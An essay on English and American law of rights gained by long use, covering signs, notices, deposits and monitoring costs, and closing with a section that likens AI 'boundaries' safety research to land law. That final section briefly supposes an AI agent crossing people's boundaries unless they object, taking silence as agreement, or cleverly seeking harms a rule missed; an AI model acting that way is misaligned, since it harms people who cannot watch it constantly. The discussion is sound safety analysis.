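Lord Justice Patten called it "the easy case" when people see a suitable sign and carry on regardless. If they have not seen one, a court must ask why. An owner who put up too few signs, or put them in the wrong places, has not given reasonable notice. If he put up enough and other people destroyed them, he has done enough and does not have to advertise his opposition elsewhere. Patten relied on the principle that nobody can acquire property rights by force or other unlawful means. A claimant could not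 avoid this principle by calling only witnesses who had missed the signs because somebody had stolen them.

This is hard on a dog walker who never saw a sign and never damaged one. In a 1987 case, Lord Justice Kerr said that use becomes contentious once the person claiming the right knows of the objection, and the dog walker did not know. Patten's answer is easier to accept for a village green, because the people who tore down the signs belonged to the same community that was claiming the right. The same answer would be harsher on a single neighbour like Mr Price if teenagers stole Mrs Hale's sign before he saw it. But both sides in *Winterburn* accepted that the same principles apply to private rights.

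The Curtis family and their employees had also occasionally challenged people in person. Patten thought these challenges were too infrequent to make the use contentious by themselves, so the case depended on the signs.

### The chip shop and the club

The Winterburns ran a fish and chip shop in Keighley, West Yorkshire, beside the narrow entrance to a Conservative club's car park. They arrived in 1987 or 1988, took a 20-year lease in 1992 and bought the freehold in 2007. According to the Court of Appeal, their suppliers stopped in the car park to unload up to nine times a week, and customers parked there while they bought food. On the whole, this did not interfere with the club.

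Until 2007, a sign on the wall at the entrance read "Private car park" and reserved the car park for club patrons, by order of the committee. The club's window had a similar sign. The first tribunal found that both were clearly visible and that nobody visiting the shop "took the slightest notice" of them.

The club's steward complained 12 to 15 times in seven years, or about twice a year, compared with as many as 468 deliveries a year. He said that the club owned the land, and said or implied that the Winterburns and their visitors had no right to park there. He also complained about customers who got in the way of club members.

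The Bennetts bought the club's premises in 2010. Two years later their tenant blocked the entrance to vehicles, and the Winterburns claimed a right to park under the doctrine of lost modern grant. They won in the First-tier Tribunal, lost in the Upper Tribunal, and then appealed.

Their barrister, Jonathan Gaunt QC, accepted that a sign would be enough if the owner could do nothing else in practice. But the club knew who was parking there and could see them ignoring the signs, so he argued that it had to approach the Winterburns directly. It could have hung a chain across the entrance, objected in person, written letters, or threatened to sue. He suggested that one stiff letter a year from the club's secretary or solicitors would have been enough. If a mild protest failed, he argued, the owner should try a stronger one, and eventually sue and pursue the case.

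Lord Justice David Richards rejected this argument. Once the owner had made its position clear with visible signs, it did not have to confront people it knew were ignoring the signs, "still less to go to the expense and trouble of legal proceedings". He reasoned that, of the millions of people in Britain who own property, most do not want a confrontation, many would be worried or frightened by one, and most cannot afford to sue. "There is a social cost to confrontation," he said, and the law should not require it of owners unless absolutely necessary. A sign is peaceful and cheap, and he could not see why people who chose to ignore one should gain a right by doing so.

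He also rejected Pumfrey's test. An owner does not have to be ready to back her objection with a barrier or a lawsuit, and she does not have to take every proportionate step to interrupt the use. It also did not matter that the club had put up its signs before the Winterburns arrived, or that it had not added another sign ordering the Winterburns' customers to leave.

A serious weakness of Gaunt's argument was that the owner's costs would have depended on how stubborn the trespassers were. She would pay only for a sign if a neighbour obeyed it, but might have to go to court if he ignored every protest. The yearly letter was a more reasonable suggestion, because it would have cost the club very little and fear of confrontation is a weaker excuse for not writing than for not arguing with a van driver. But if the law requires a letter when someone ignores a sign, it is hard to explain why it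 should require nothing more when he ignores the letter.

### Did the club acquiesce?

The decision is harder to reconcile with the older idea of acquiescence. In *Dalton v Angus*, Mr Justice Fry said that an owner acquiesces if she has the power to stop a use and refrains for long enough. The club could have stopped every delivery with a chain but did not do so for about 20 years, so on a literal reading it acquiesced.

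David Richards acknowledged that Fry's words and some other old authorities suggested that an owner had to obstruct the use or sue, but later judges had accepted that protest could be enough. Whatever the law had once been, he held, an owner no longer had to take physical or legal steps to avoid acquiescing. In effect, acquiescence now means failing to object, which is close to the rule Maine's judges adopted a century earlier.

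A sign that nobody enforces may be misleading. In *Sunningwell*, the House of Lords asked how the villagers' use would have looked to the owner. It seems fair to ask also how the owner's attitude would have looked to the people using the land. After 15 years, the Winterburns could understandably have thought that the club minded only when a van blocked its members. The steward's complaints about obstruction support that reading, but his assertions that they had no right to park count against it.

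The best reply is that the Winterburns had to prove that the club had not objected, and they passed its objection on the sign every day. If they thought the club no longer objected, they could have asked. The Upper Tribunal also accepted that a sign could stop being enough. Estates Gazette reported that a sign that is there from day to day makes letters unnecessary unless it has become redundant, which nobody suggested in Keighley. A sign might well become redundant if the steward waved delivery vans in for years.

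The Court of Appeal's rule is better than Pumfrey's, but it really rests on the judge's view of the burden of quarrels. Acquiescence alone does not explain why a sign on a wall still counts as an objection after 20 years in which nobody has acted on it. David Richards began by saying that prescription exists to make the law reflect long use, but in Keighley the law now does not reflect that use.

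The Winterburns did keep a right for their customers to walk across the car park. In the Upper Tribunal's *Bennett v Winterburn*, Judge Purle pointed out that the signs dealt only with parking, and the Bennetts then accepted that they could not defeat that claim. The club might have prevented both rights if its signs had read "Private property" instead of "Private car park".

### A sign the size of a brick

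The wording was the main issue in *Nicholson v Hale*, though it had not mattered much in *Winterburn*. Derby Terrace is a row of 1830s houses in Nottingham with a raised walkway leading to the front doors. Ian and Jacqueline Hale were solicitors who practised at number 6. They and their visitors took a short cut from the street up an open metal staircase on the forecourt of number 4. In November 2020 the new owners of number 4 removed the staircase over a weekend without warning them, and the Hales claimed a right of way.

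A 20 by 6 centimetre sign on the wall near the top of the stairs read "This staircase and forecourt is private property", with "No public right of way" underneath.

The Hales said the sign was too small and too high to read. They did not recall seeing it, and no other witness said they had read it. But the first judge found that anyone climbing the stairs could have read it, and Mr Justice Edwin Johnson, sitting in the Upper Tribunal, upheld that finding. He asked whether a reasonable person using the staircase would have seen and read the sign, not whether the Hales had. He could not read the words in any of the photographs or film, but none had been taken from the top of the stairs, and the stairs were gone.

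The first judge had nevertheless decided for the Hales, because the sign denied only a public right of way and they were claiming a private one. She thought the result would have been different if the sign had said "No right of way".

Johnson disagreed. He read "private property" to mean that only the owner, and anyone the owner authorised, could use the staircase, and thought the second line reinforced this. He applied Judge Waksman's principle that a notice should be read in a common-sense way, and thought a reasonable person would not conclude from the word "public" that private use was still allowed.

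Waksman had also said that the reasonable user has the actual user's information. The actual users here were two solicitors, who were more likely than most people to know the difference between public and private rights of way. Johnson did not assume that the reasonable user had their legal training. That seems sensible, since their visitors climbed the same stairs, and a sign's effect should not depend on whether the reader is a lawyer.

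The owners won partly because an old photograph showed the sign in place in July 2000, though nobody could prove when it first went up. The Hales had used the stairs for the benefit of number 6 from no later than December 1996, so they could show less than four years of use before July 2000. The owners bought number 4 only in May 2020, so somebody else had put up the sign that protected them.

### "No public right of way" in Smethwick

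Johnson did not decide whether the words "No public right of way" would have been enough by themselves. Six weeks later, in *Sagier v Kaur*, the Upper Tribunal held that those words alone were not enough on different facts.

Barratt Homes built nine houses on a private road beside Victoria Park in Smethwick, near Birmingham, in 1999. The road was a row of adjoining driveways, so residents had to cross each other's land to reach the public streets at either end. According to Estates Gazette's *'No public right of way' depends on context*, Barratt put up a low timber barrier to stop cars, but people could step over it. In 2000 residents fixed two signs reading "No public right of way" to the park railings. Other people often removed the signs, and the residents replaced them from time to time until 2005. In 2000 or 2001, some residents put up a waist-high metal fence with a gap of about two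 metres for pedestrians.

In September 2020, one household closed the gap with a picket fence. A neighbour who had used the route applied that December to register a private right of way on foot. The First-tier Tribunal rejected his claim, but Martin Rodger KC allowed his appeal.

The fence did not defeat the claim under the Prescription Act 1832, because it had been there for only about three months, not the required year. The household also objected in person in late September 2020, but by then the neighbour had completed his 20 years. That left the signs, and according to Estates Gazette's *Sagier v Kaur*, the tribunal asked what they would have conveyed to someone who owned a house on the private road and knew its history. Such a person would have known that residents regularly crossed each other's frontages and that the barriers had left room for pedestrians, and would have thought the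 signs were for outsiders, not for a neighbour living a door or two away. The signs did not make the neighbour's use contentious because they were ambiguous.

The wording of the signs decided the case. If they had made his use contentious from 2000 to 2005, he would have had only 15 years of qualifying use afterwards and would have lost.

Paul Wilmshurst won both appeals, acting for the owners in *Nicholson* and, as New Square Chambers' *Paul Wilmshurst successful in Upper Tribunal (Lands Chamber) easement case* (2024) reports, for the neighbour in *Sagier*. The two decisions are compatible because the signs and their settings differed. The Nottingham sign named the staircase and forecourt and called them private property. The Smethwick signs didn't name the land or call it private, and they hung beside a gap that residents had deliberately left open. Being a neighbour does not alone explain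 the different outcomes, since the Hales' practice was next door but one to the staircase.

Solicitors are still cautious about relying on *Nicholson*. Charles Russell Speechlys answered "Possibly" when it considered whether a sign with the Nottingham wording would prevent neighbours from gaining a private right of way.

### Later tribunal decisions

A much more strongly worded sign failed in *John Gordon Irwin & Anor v John Graham Sykes & Anor* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025). The Irwins had driven along a grassed track in Osmotherley, North Yorkshire, since 2002 to reach the back of their property. The Sykeses bought the track in 2014. In about April 2015 they put a barrier with a lockable chain across the entrance and a small green sign on the wall that read "Private Property Keep Out". The barrier stayed for four years. The Irwins never got a key, but Mr Sykes came and unlocked it whenever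 they wanted to drive through.

By then the Irwins had used the track for less than 13 years, so an effective objection would have defeated their claim. Judge Ewan Paton accepted that the sign might normally have applied to everyone, but he thought that in this setting the Irwins could reasonably take it as a warning to outsiders. Both families wanted to keep strangers off the track, and Mr Sykes had never refused to let the Irwins through or said that he was giving them permission.

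The decision is a weak precedent. The Sykeses had agreed in an earlier settlement, in 2021, not to oppose the Irwins' application. When they opposed it anyway, the judge barred them from taking further part, so nobody argued the case for the sign or cross-examined the Irwins. The judge also accepted that the two families had disputed each other's rights between 2015 and 2019, but he still counted those years towards the 20. That is hard to reconcile with *Newnham v Willison*, the 1987 case in which solicitors' letters about obstructions were enough to make a use contentious.

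Part of Judge Paton's explanation was that a protest does not "interrupt" use under the 1832 Act unless something actually stops the use. That is correct but incomplete. If protests had no effect under the Act, *Winterburn* would protect owners only against claims under lost modern grant. He gave a better account a few weeks later in the First-tier Tribunal's *Geoffrey Bewley & Ors v John Godfrey Russell & Anor* (2026), where he said that use must be without force whether the claim is under the Act or lost modern grant. A protest can therefore defeat a claim under the Act because it makes the use contentious, even though it is not an interruption.

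*Bewley* concerned parking on a private road near Bognor Regis. In May 2022 the road's owners served a "Statutory Statement of Intent" on all the residents, saying that the parking bays would go at the end of the month and that anyone who parked there afterwards would be trespassing. The notice cited a "Private Roads Act 1988", which does not exist, and the neighbour who mainly wrote the notice said she had got the reference from a book. Both sides still agreed that the notice made later parking contentious, and the judge called the notice "somewhat bizarre but unequivocal".

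The Bewleys bought their house in December 2005, so they had parked for only about 16 years before the 2022 notice. They could not prove that the house's earlier owners had parked there, and they lost. Another resident, Mrs Hudson, had lived on the road since 1994. The notice came too late to stop a claim based on her use, so the landowners had to argue mainly that she had parked with their permission.

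### Wording, position and upkeep

Judge Waksman's restatement drew on two other disputes over signs and recreation. At Redcar, a golf club's notice had warned that it was "dangerous to trespass on the golf course". Mr Justice Sullivan pointed out that the club could easily have written "Keep out" or "Do not trespass". In another Oxford case, it was enough that the city council's sign described the land as private property and prohibited access without the council's express consent.

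| Words on the sign | Use that continued | Did the sign make it contentious? |
|---|---|---|
| "Private car park", for club patrons only (Keighley) | Parking by the chip shop's suppliers and customers | Yes, but not walking |
| Staircase and forecourt "private property", "no public right of way" (Nottingham) | Neighbours' short cut | Yes |
| "No public right of way" (Smethwick) | Walking by a resident of the private road | No |
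| "No public right of way", beside paths (Warneford Meadow) | Recreation across the whole meadow | No |
| "Private property keep out" (Osmotherley) | Driving by a neighbour whom the owner let through | No |
| "Dangerous to trespass" (Redcar) | Recreation on the golf course | No |
| Private property, no access without the council's consent (Oxford) | Recreation | Yes |

The safest signs state who may use the land, because everyone else can tell that they may not. The Winterburns could tell that the Keighley sign excluded them, although it was not aimed at them, because they knew they were not parking as club patrons. If a sign mentions only the public, a neighbour can argue that it was not meant for him. The sign on Mrs Hale's gatepost, "Private yard, no way through", should therefore be enough against Mr Price. The sign on her field reads "Private land. No public right of way". She would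 be safer with "No right of way, public or private", which is close to what Mr Hale said the Nottingham owner should have written.

If she puts up a "Keep out" sign but opens the gate for Mr Price whenever he asks, a tribunal may decide, as in *Osmotherley*, that the sign was not meant for him. The Court of Appeal does not require her to write to him, but a letter with his name on it would prevent that argument. In *Bewley*, each resident was served with a notice, so they could hardly claim it was meant for somebody else.

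The sign must also be where people using the land will pass it. A very small one was enough in Nottingham because everyone who took the short cut had to climb past it. On a large site with many ways in, one sign may not be enough. Judge Waksman thought an owner who wanted to contest recreation across the whole of Warneford Meadow would have needed many more.

If somebody removes a sign, the owner should replace it. The Curtis family did so for years, which later helped Betterment to win its case. The golf club at Redcar gave up after vandals had defeated three attempts to restore its notices, and Sullivan took that into account, along with the notices' vague wording. The sign at the entrance in Keighley disappeared in 2007, when the building it was on came down. If nobody had put up another or blocked the cars, drivers could have completed a new 20-year period of parking in 2027.

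Owners also need to keep proof. According to Estates Gazette's report of *Sagier*, a claimant who proves 20 years of open use is presumed to have used the land as of right, and the owner must then produce evidence of an objection. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Paul Raymond Bradley v Whatton Developments Ltd* (2026), a couple in Nottinghamshire had used a farm track since 1994 for deliveries and gardening. The developer who bought the land in 2022 relied on the previous owner's evidence that he had kept a gate locked from 1997. The judge did not believe him, partly because he also admitted that dog walkers had used the track, and the couple won their right of way. A dated photograph of a clear sign from before 2014 would probably have helped the developer more than the previous owner's recollection.

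## What the tools cost owners, and how much watching the law should demand

Mrs Hale can put up one small sign to stop Mr Price from gaining a right of way. Filing papers with the council to protect her field will cost her several hundred pounds, and if he refuses to give up the vegetable strip, she may have to pay for a lawsuit. She also has to notice in time what he is doing, and remember to renew any protection that expires.

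### Fees, renewals and forgetting

According to Leicestershire County Council's *Highway statements and declarations*, a highway statement costs at least £550 and each declaration at least £280. The council also recommends a £40 search of the definitive map. If Mrs Hale's field is in Leicestershire, she would pay at least £590 in 2026, then at least £280 for a declaration by 2046 and for another within every 20 years after that. At current minimum fees, renewing every 20 years averages £14 a year. If she also wants to keep the field from becoming a village green, a joint application costs £1,000 for up to half a hectare.

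The form needs some care because mistakes can invalidate the filing. Every owner of the land must sign it, unless a representative with power to sell the land signs instead. If Mrs Hale's map shows a path that the council has never recorded, walkers may use the map as evidence that she has dedicated the path. This may be why agents submitted nearly all of the roughly 60 applications the council lists since late 2015.

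Large landowners seem to be the main users of the procedure. Hampshire County Council's public register, *Landowner statements*, contains 799 deposits, including some from the Forestry Commission and the Woodland Trust. One owner can make many deposits, and the Ministry of Defence made five of the ten in one run of entries. The number of owners is therefore probably well below 799, in a county of more than a million people.

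The table compares the main tools, using Leicestershire's fees for the English deposits.

| Tool | First cost | Upkeep | Who must learn of it | Who has to sue | If the owner forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign forbidding entry (England) | A sign | Replace it if it disappears | People using the land, who must be able to see it | The user, if he claims a right | A new 20-year period can begin once the sign has gone |
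| Locked gate across a private way (England) | A gate and padlock | Keep it locked for a year | The user, who must also know who locked it | The user, within the year | If she unlocks it early, it is not an interruption under the 1832 Act |
| Highway statement and declarations (England) | £550, then £280 for the first declaration | £280 at least every 20 years | The council, which publishes the papers | Nobody: walkers apply to the council | The public may complete 20 years of use |
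| Landowner statement against a village green (England) | £1,000 together with a highway statement | A new statement within 20 years | The council, which posts a notice on the land | Nobody: local people apply to the council within a year | Local people may complete a new 20 years |
| Six-day notice (Massachusetts) | A notice, and fees if she records it | None | Nobody in particular | The user, who can sue at once | Nothing: the protection continues |
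| Permission signs (California) | One at each entrance, or one every 200 feet | Replace missing signs | Nobody in particular | The user | A new five-year period may begin once the signs have gone |
| Recorded permission (California) | A recording fee and registered post | None | Any particular user, by post | The user | Nothing, until she revokes it |
| Letter permitting an occupier to stay (England) | A stamp | Keep a copy | The occupier | The owner, if he stays after she withdraws permission | Nothing, until she withdraws it |
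| Lawsuit to recover land (England) | Court fees, and usually a lawyer | Pursue the case and enforce the judgment | The occupier | The owner | If she abandons the case, his time keeps running |

English owners who use deposits have the most to remember, because a deposit lapses if they stop renewing it, according to North Lincolnshire Council's *Register of Statutory declarations*. Renewal is far less work than the yearly proclamation the Roman emperors thought too much to ask of landlords, but a deadline 20 years away is easier to miss than an annual one. If the owner sells the land in between, the buyer has to know about the deadline too.

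### When does it pay to inspect?

A landowner who lives near her land can watch it for almost nothing. But suppose Mrs Hale also owns a distant wood, and each visit to check its boundaries costs her £200 in travel and time. A neighbour might fence off a strip worth £5,000. If he needs 12 years to gain it, she can visit every ten years and still have about two years to sue, so inspection costs her £20 a year.

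If the chance that somebody starts a successful occupation is one in 1,000 each year, she can expect to lose £5 a year by never visiting. It is cheaper for her to stay at home. Visiting pays only if the yearly chance is above one in 250, because £5,000 divided by 250 is £20. A shorter period makes watching more expensive:

| Years the occupier needs | She visits every | Cost per year | Visiting pays if the yearly chance of loss is above |
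|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | £50 | 1 in 100 |
| 12 | 10 years | £20 | 1 in 250 |
| 20 | 18 years | £11 | 1 in 450 |

The calculation leaves out interest and the cost of acting on what she finds. If a lawsuit would cost her £10,000, finding the fence may do her little good unless the neighbour concedes after receiving a letter.

The chance of losing land is probably low for most owners. The Center for Rural Affairs, a Nebraska organisation, counted 5,046 American court cases from 1960 to 2015 that mentioned adverse possession, or about 90 a year. This is only a rough guide, because a case can mention the doctrine without anyone losing land, and the count misses owners who give up land without going to court.

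The calculation is different for land that somebody wants to build on. Defra's *Impact Assessment of the consultation* (2011) describes an application to register a village green at Oulton St Michael in Suffolk. One of the owners, the Norwich Diocesan Board of Finance, spent £49,445 on lawyers and about £3,000 on other professionals. It won, but it would have lost about £300,000 of development value if the application had succeeded. A £1,000 deposit is worth paying if it removes even a one-in-50 chance of a bill of more than £52,000.

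Developers could also insure against a village green claim for between 0.2% and 0.5% of the value of the finished site, or £4,000 to £10,000 on a £2 million development. A developer can easily absorb this cost, but an owner with one small paddock has no development to fund her precautions.

### Shorter and longer periods

Ellickson's *Adverse Possession and Perpetuities Law* (1986) gives the fullest account of how a shorter or longer period for adverse possession burdens each side. He points out that adverse possession makes owners "police against intruders". If the period is short, owners must inspect more often or worry more about losing their land. A short period also gives squatters more to gain, so more of them will look for land to take.

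If the period is long, the occupier waits longer to find out whether he can stay, and he has built more of his life there by the time anyone evicts him. Very short and very long periods both hurt buyers. If the period were an hour, a squatter could gain the land between the buyer's last inspection and the sale, while a very long period leaves old claims open and makes title searches more expensive. Judges would hear more cases if the period were short, but a long period would make cases harder to decide because witnesses would have to remember further back.

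When Ellickson added up these costs, the total was lowest at about ten years. But he had drawn the cost curves from intuition and warned readers not to take that figure seriously. He thought anything from five to 15 years was reasonable, and admitted that knowing most American states already fell in that range may have influenced him. His argument is good enough to rule out one year and 50 years, but not to choose between California's five years and England's 12.

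He also argued that periods should get shorter as monitoring gets cheaper, and gave barbed wire and the aeroplane as examples. On that reasoning, security cameras and satellite photographs would justify even shorter periods. But cameras only make it easier for owners to find out that someone is using their land. Mrs Hale already sees Mr Price from her kitchen every morning. She dreads a quarrel with him, and quarrels were the burden that mattered most to the court in *Winterburn*.

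Miceli and Sirmans (2003), in *Time-Limited Property Rights and Investment Incentives*, turned part of this argument into a model. Let *t* be the length of the period, *p(t)* the chance that a previous owner turns up with an old claim and takes the land back, and *m(t)* the cost of enough monitoring to keep squatters out. A longer period raises *p* and lowers *m*. The current owner spends *x* on developing the land, which makes it worth *V(x)*, and each extra pound adds less value than the one before. She chooses *x* to maximise

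(1 − *p(t)*)*V(x)* − *x* − *m(t)*

She therefore stops spending when (1 − *p(t)*)*V′(x)* = 1, where *V′(x)* is the value that one more pound would add. The greater the risk of an old claim, the less she spends. At the best period, a slight extension would lose as much through reduced investment as it would save in monitoring.

Suppose spending *x* thousand pounds makes the land worth 20√*x* thousand pounds. With no risk of an old claim, the owner spends £100,000 and the land is worth £200,000, a gain of £100,000. With a 10% risk, she spends £81,000 and the land is worth £180,000 to whoever ends up with it, a gain of £99,000. Her investment falls by almost a fifth, but the total gain falls by only 1%. If a longer period created that risk, it would still be worthwhile if it saved more than £1,000 in monitoring.

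On these figures, a small risk of old claims is a weak reason for a short period. Miceli and Sirmans also note that under registered title, a past owner with a good claim gets money instead of the land, so the current owner's investment is not at risk. That leaves monitoring as the main concern in their model, and a longer period always reduces the amount owners must do. This supports Parliament's decision in 2002 to stop registered owners from losing land simply because 12 years had passed.

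### Tests against the evidence

American states differ widely in how long use must last before it becomes a legal right, from five years to 40 by Miceli and Sirmans's count. In *Property Rights by Squatting* (2001), Baker, Miceli and colleagues used data from 46 states to test whether these periods reflect a balance between the risk of claims by past owners and the cost of expelling squatters. They found evidence consistent with that theory. Netter, Hersch and Manson had studied the differences in 1986, and Miceli and Sirmans cite both studies as explaining the variation.

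Such comparisons support the theory only modestly. There are few states to compare, and they differ in many ways besides their land law. History may explain some periods better than economics does. Ellickson notes that 20 years was once standard because of an English statute of 1623, so a state may have a 20-year period because nobody has changed it. Comparing statutes also can't show whether owners in five-year states inspect their land more often.

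*Use It or Lose It* (Raz 2018) uses a better method to find out what the laws did, studying changes in state legislation between 1840 and 1920. When legislators made titles less secure, farm output rose, mainly because people used more of the land. Investment in farms also rose, which fits Miceli and Sirmans's model, though one might expect insecure owners to invest less.

The finding is a good argument for putting pressure on absent owners of idle farmland in a country that was still being settled, but a poor one for putting pressure on Mrs Hale. Mr Price's walks across her yard don't increase farm output, and an owner today may have left a wood uncultivated on purpose. The finding also doesn't show whether the people who lost their land thought the larger harvest justified the loss.

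*Acquisitive Prescription*, a chapter in a comparative book on property law, is much less favourable to long possession. It argues that rules based on possession can hardly be justified on economic grounds, even where the possessor acts in good faith, because another doctrine can settle boundary disputes. But it accepts that prescription based on registration, title and good faith can be efficient under certain conditions.

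### Who should have to watch?

The best reason to require owners to watch their land is that evidence gets worse with time. If Mrs Hale objects in the third year, both neighbours can remember when the crossing began and what they said to each other. If she waits until the thirtieth, a judge may have to choose between two honest people who remember a gate differently. By then, Mr Price may also have arranged his life around the path.

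But requiring owners to watch their land is hardest on those least able to do it. An owner who lives abroad cannot see a new fence. Leicestershire's minimum fee is the same whether the land is worth £5,000 or £300,000. A timid owner may be able to afford a sign but fear her neighbour's reaction to it. Ellickson adds that an owner who has never heard of adverse possession spends nothing on watching and doesn't worry about it, but may take the loss especially badly.

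*Adverse Possession Against the States*, a law review article, recommends complete protection from adverse possession for all state-owned land, partly because states have limited budgets for enforcement. That is a fair reason, but it applies even more strongly to some private owners, such as a pensioner who owns a distant wood and has no enforcement budget.

Legislators could instead ask more of the claimant when the owner has more to lose. Inaraja Vera explains that courts see adverse possession as a heavier burden on owners than prescription, so claimants usually have to prove more, such as exclusive possession and, in some states, payment of the taxes. He proposes that legislators set the requirements for each kind of right according to how broad it is and how far it shuts the owner out. A neighbour who claimed most of a garden as an "easement" would then have to prove much more than one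 who claimed a footpath. The new rules would not apply to people who had already begun using the land.

Owners do not need to sue to bring a disagreement into the open while the evidence is fresh, because a dated notice that reaches the neighbour does the same. Owners will put off objecting if it is expensive, so requiring lawsuits would probably bring disputes out later, or not at all. The six-day notice in Massachusetts is cheap enough to encourage early objections, but the neighbour may never see it.

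The user could also do more. Mr Price knows that he is crossing the yard, and he could easily ask whether Mrs Hale minds. He has a reason not to, because her permission would stop his use from counting towards a right. Squatters on registered land in England already have to come forward by applying to the registry. A similar rule for easements would spare owners much of the watching. But most owners would presumably object as soon as they heard of a claim, so few neighbours would gain rights by long use.

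### Side effects of easy objection

When owners can object easily, the people affected may not find out. A highway statement by itself puts no notice on the path. The Open Spaces Society points out that walkers may see one if the owner combines the statement with a landowner statement against village greens. Leicestershire publishes notices of current applications online, but people must make an appointment to inspect its existing register while it builds an online one.

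Owners can reply, as Lord Hoffmann did, that walkers' groups know where to look, but that is little help to a villager who has walked a path for 15 years and belongs to no group. Councils already post notices on land for village greens, so posting one at each end of a well-used path would add little to a £550 application.

Fear of claims can also make owners close land they would otherwise have left open. Defra warned in 2011 that owners might exclude everyone because of the village green rules, even where public use fell well short of what registration required. Some owners shut people out after someone applied to register the land, and the public could lose access for good even if the application failed.

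Giving owners a cheap way to object is a good answer to this problem, because they can then leave the paths open. Lancashire County Council reminds owners that a deposit allows this. A "Keep out" sign works less well, because considerate walkers will obey it and others will ignore it. An owner who does not mind visitors should use a deposit or a sign giving permission.

Deposits can also prompt the claims that owners hope to avoid, especially when groups such as the Open Spaces Society urge people to respond to them. For a village green, the one-year deadline gives local people even more reason to hurry. An owner who has heard nothing from the villagers for 25 years may reasonably fear that making a deposit will lead them to claim.

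If the villagers have already completed 20 years of unopposed use, however, the deposit only makes them bring their existing claim while the witnesses are still alive, which is what supporters of vigilance want. But once the 20 years are over, the law gives owners the wrong incentive. If the villagers have used her land for 12 years, Mrs Hale should file at once, but after 22 years she may do better to say nothing and hope that people forget.

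Claims are also expensive for the people who bring them. Local residents raised £45,000 for the legal costs of registering Warneford Meadow, and Defra put the average cost of a public inquiry into a village green in England at £15,709. Defra expected landowner statements to reduce the number of such cases, but also to make it harder for communities to protect green space they valued.

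## AI designed to respect boundaries: who has to object, and how often

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and groups. Andrew Critch began publishing on the idea in 2022. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, and Chris Lakin developed the idea further. They hope to define AI safety partly as not crossing such boundaries.

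An AI system built this way could respect people's boundaries without working out what everybody wants. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin points out that you can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without asking about its preferences. He quotes Critch, who aims to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". Similarly, anyone can see where Mrs Hale's yard ends, even if she hasn't decided whether she minds Mr Price's walks.

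Land law suggests that setting a boundary for an AI system is not enough. If the system may cross it unless somebody objects, people have to watch the system, and some will miss crossings or give up.

### What counts as a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary by cause and effect, rather than using the word for just any rule or social norm. A living system has an inside, which he calls the viscera, and a boundary that roughly separates the inside from the rest of the world. The passive part of the boundary carries influence inward and the active part carries it outward. For a person, the eyes and ears are mostly passive, and the hands and voice are active. The inside and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this structure.

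He calls this an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a layer that separates two parts of a system so that, once you know the layer's state, also knowing the state of the outside doesn't help you predict what the inside will do next. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the idea with a human and an environment, each influencing itself over time, and a boundary between them.

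Let *V* be the viscera, *A* and *P* the active and passive parts of the boundary, and *E* the environment, with a prime marking the next moment. Infiltration is then

*I*((*V′*, *A′*); *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. If a man shouts at Mrs Hale, the sound reaches her through her ears. Once you know what her ears picked up, you can predict her reaction equally well without knowing about the man, so infiltration is zero. If somebody changed her thoughts through a brain implant, her senses would not explain the change, and infiltration would rise. A similar measure in the other direction, exfiltration, captures what leaks out of her by any route except her own words and actions, which is roughly a loss of privacy.

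The result depends on which possible histories the calculation includes. If nobody in those histories ever attacks Mrs Hale, we can learn little from low infiltration about how well her boundary would hold.

davidad's account of crossing a boundary starts from a simplified model of a person, in which influence passes only through the usual channels. An action "pierces" the boundary if it makes that model worse at predicting what happens. Ordinary speech does not, even if it distracts you. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside probably does, because the model expects people to be able to walk out. davidad was less sure about advertising and called it a weak point of the idea. An advertisement reaches people through their eyes and ears, but a sufficiently persuasive one might still overwhelm their judgment.

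### Consent, and harm that crosses nothing

An AI system could also overprotect boundaries. davidad gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery to remove a tumour. The surgeon's blade crosses her physical boundary, so an overzealous system would stop the operation even though she had consented. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would let people consent to a crossing. davidad thought it would be better than his own version if it worked, but he could not see how to fill in the mathematics. Lakin accepts that consent makes the surgery acceptable, but says there are many other cases in which it does not excuse a crossing.

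A more serious objection is that an AI system can do grave harm without crossing a person's boundary, for example by withholding a cure from someone who is dying. davidad accepted that destroying all of a person's food without touching her body would almost certainly not cross her boundary either, so he also wanted to give AI systems some positive goals, such as providing clean water and food.

A commenter on Lakin's post imagined someone who wants to hurt a man called Steve, and who does it by creating minds that Steve would care about and making them suffer without telling him. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary. Lakin's allies could extend the boundary to cover whatever Steve cares about, but a clever AI system with the goal of hurting him could look for harms the extension had missed. The commenter concluded that Steve needs a say in which preferences about him an AI system adopts.

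This objection shows that boundaries are not a complete definition of safety. It is weaker against Lakin's claim, that they cover a good part of it. A rule against entering houses is useful even though people can be cruel from the street.

Lakin also wants to help people defend their own boundaries. In *Protecting agent boundaries*, he breaks a violation down into a threat, a collision and a failed defence, and suggests ways to prevent each. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares protection from the outside to keeping a child indoors all day, and suggests making people stronger instead. For example, an AI assistant might filter out attempts to manipulate its user.

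Lakin thinks that people who are distracted by others should usually become less distractible rather than blame them, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and anyone who lets others dictate where those boundaries lie can "get mugged too easily". He makes an exception for extreme cases, such as blowing an airhorn in someone's ear. His worry about false claims is reasonable, but self-defence is easiest for people with time, money and confidence, and the owner who is too timid to confront her neighbour would need the most help.

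### Five designs

An AI agent is a system that takes actions such as running programs, sending emails or buying things. Its designers could give people several ways to keep it out. The table compares five designs with the legal tools they most resemble. Critch, davidad and Lakin do not make these comparisons with land law, which are only analogies.

| Design | Closest legal tool | What the person has to do | If she does nothing |
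|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before each crossing | A visitor who asks permission every time | Answer every request | The agent stays out |
| Standing rule | The sign on Mrs Hale's gatepost | Write the rule and keep it up to date | The agent may cross |
| Central register | A highway statement lodged with the council | Register, and perhaps renew | The agent may cross |
| Repeated objection | Closing a path for one day every year | Notice what the agent does and keep objecting | The agent may cross, and may take her silence as agreement |
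| Immunity | California's rule that nobody can gain public land by long possession | Nothing | The agent stays out |

Only the first and last designs protect someone who is ill, asleep or unaware that the agent exists. The first has a drawback even for the person it protects, because an agent that gets no answer cannot do anything useful either.

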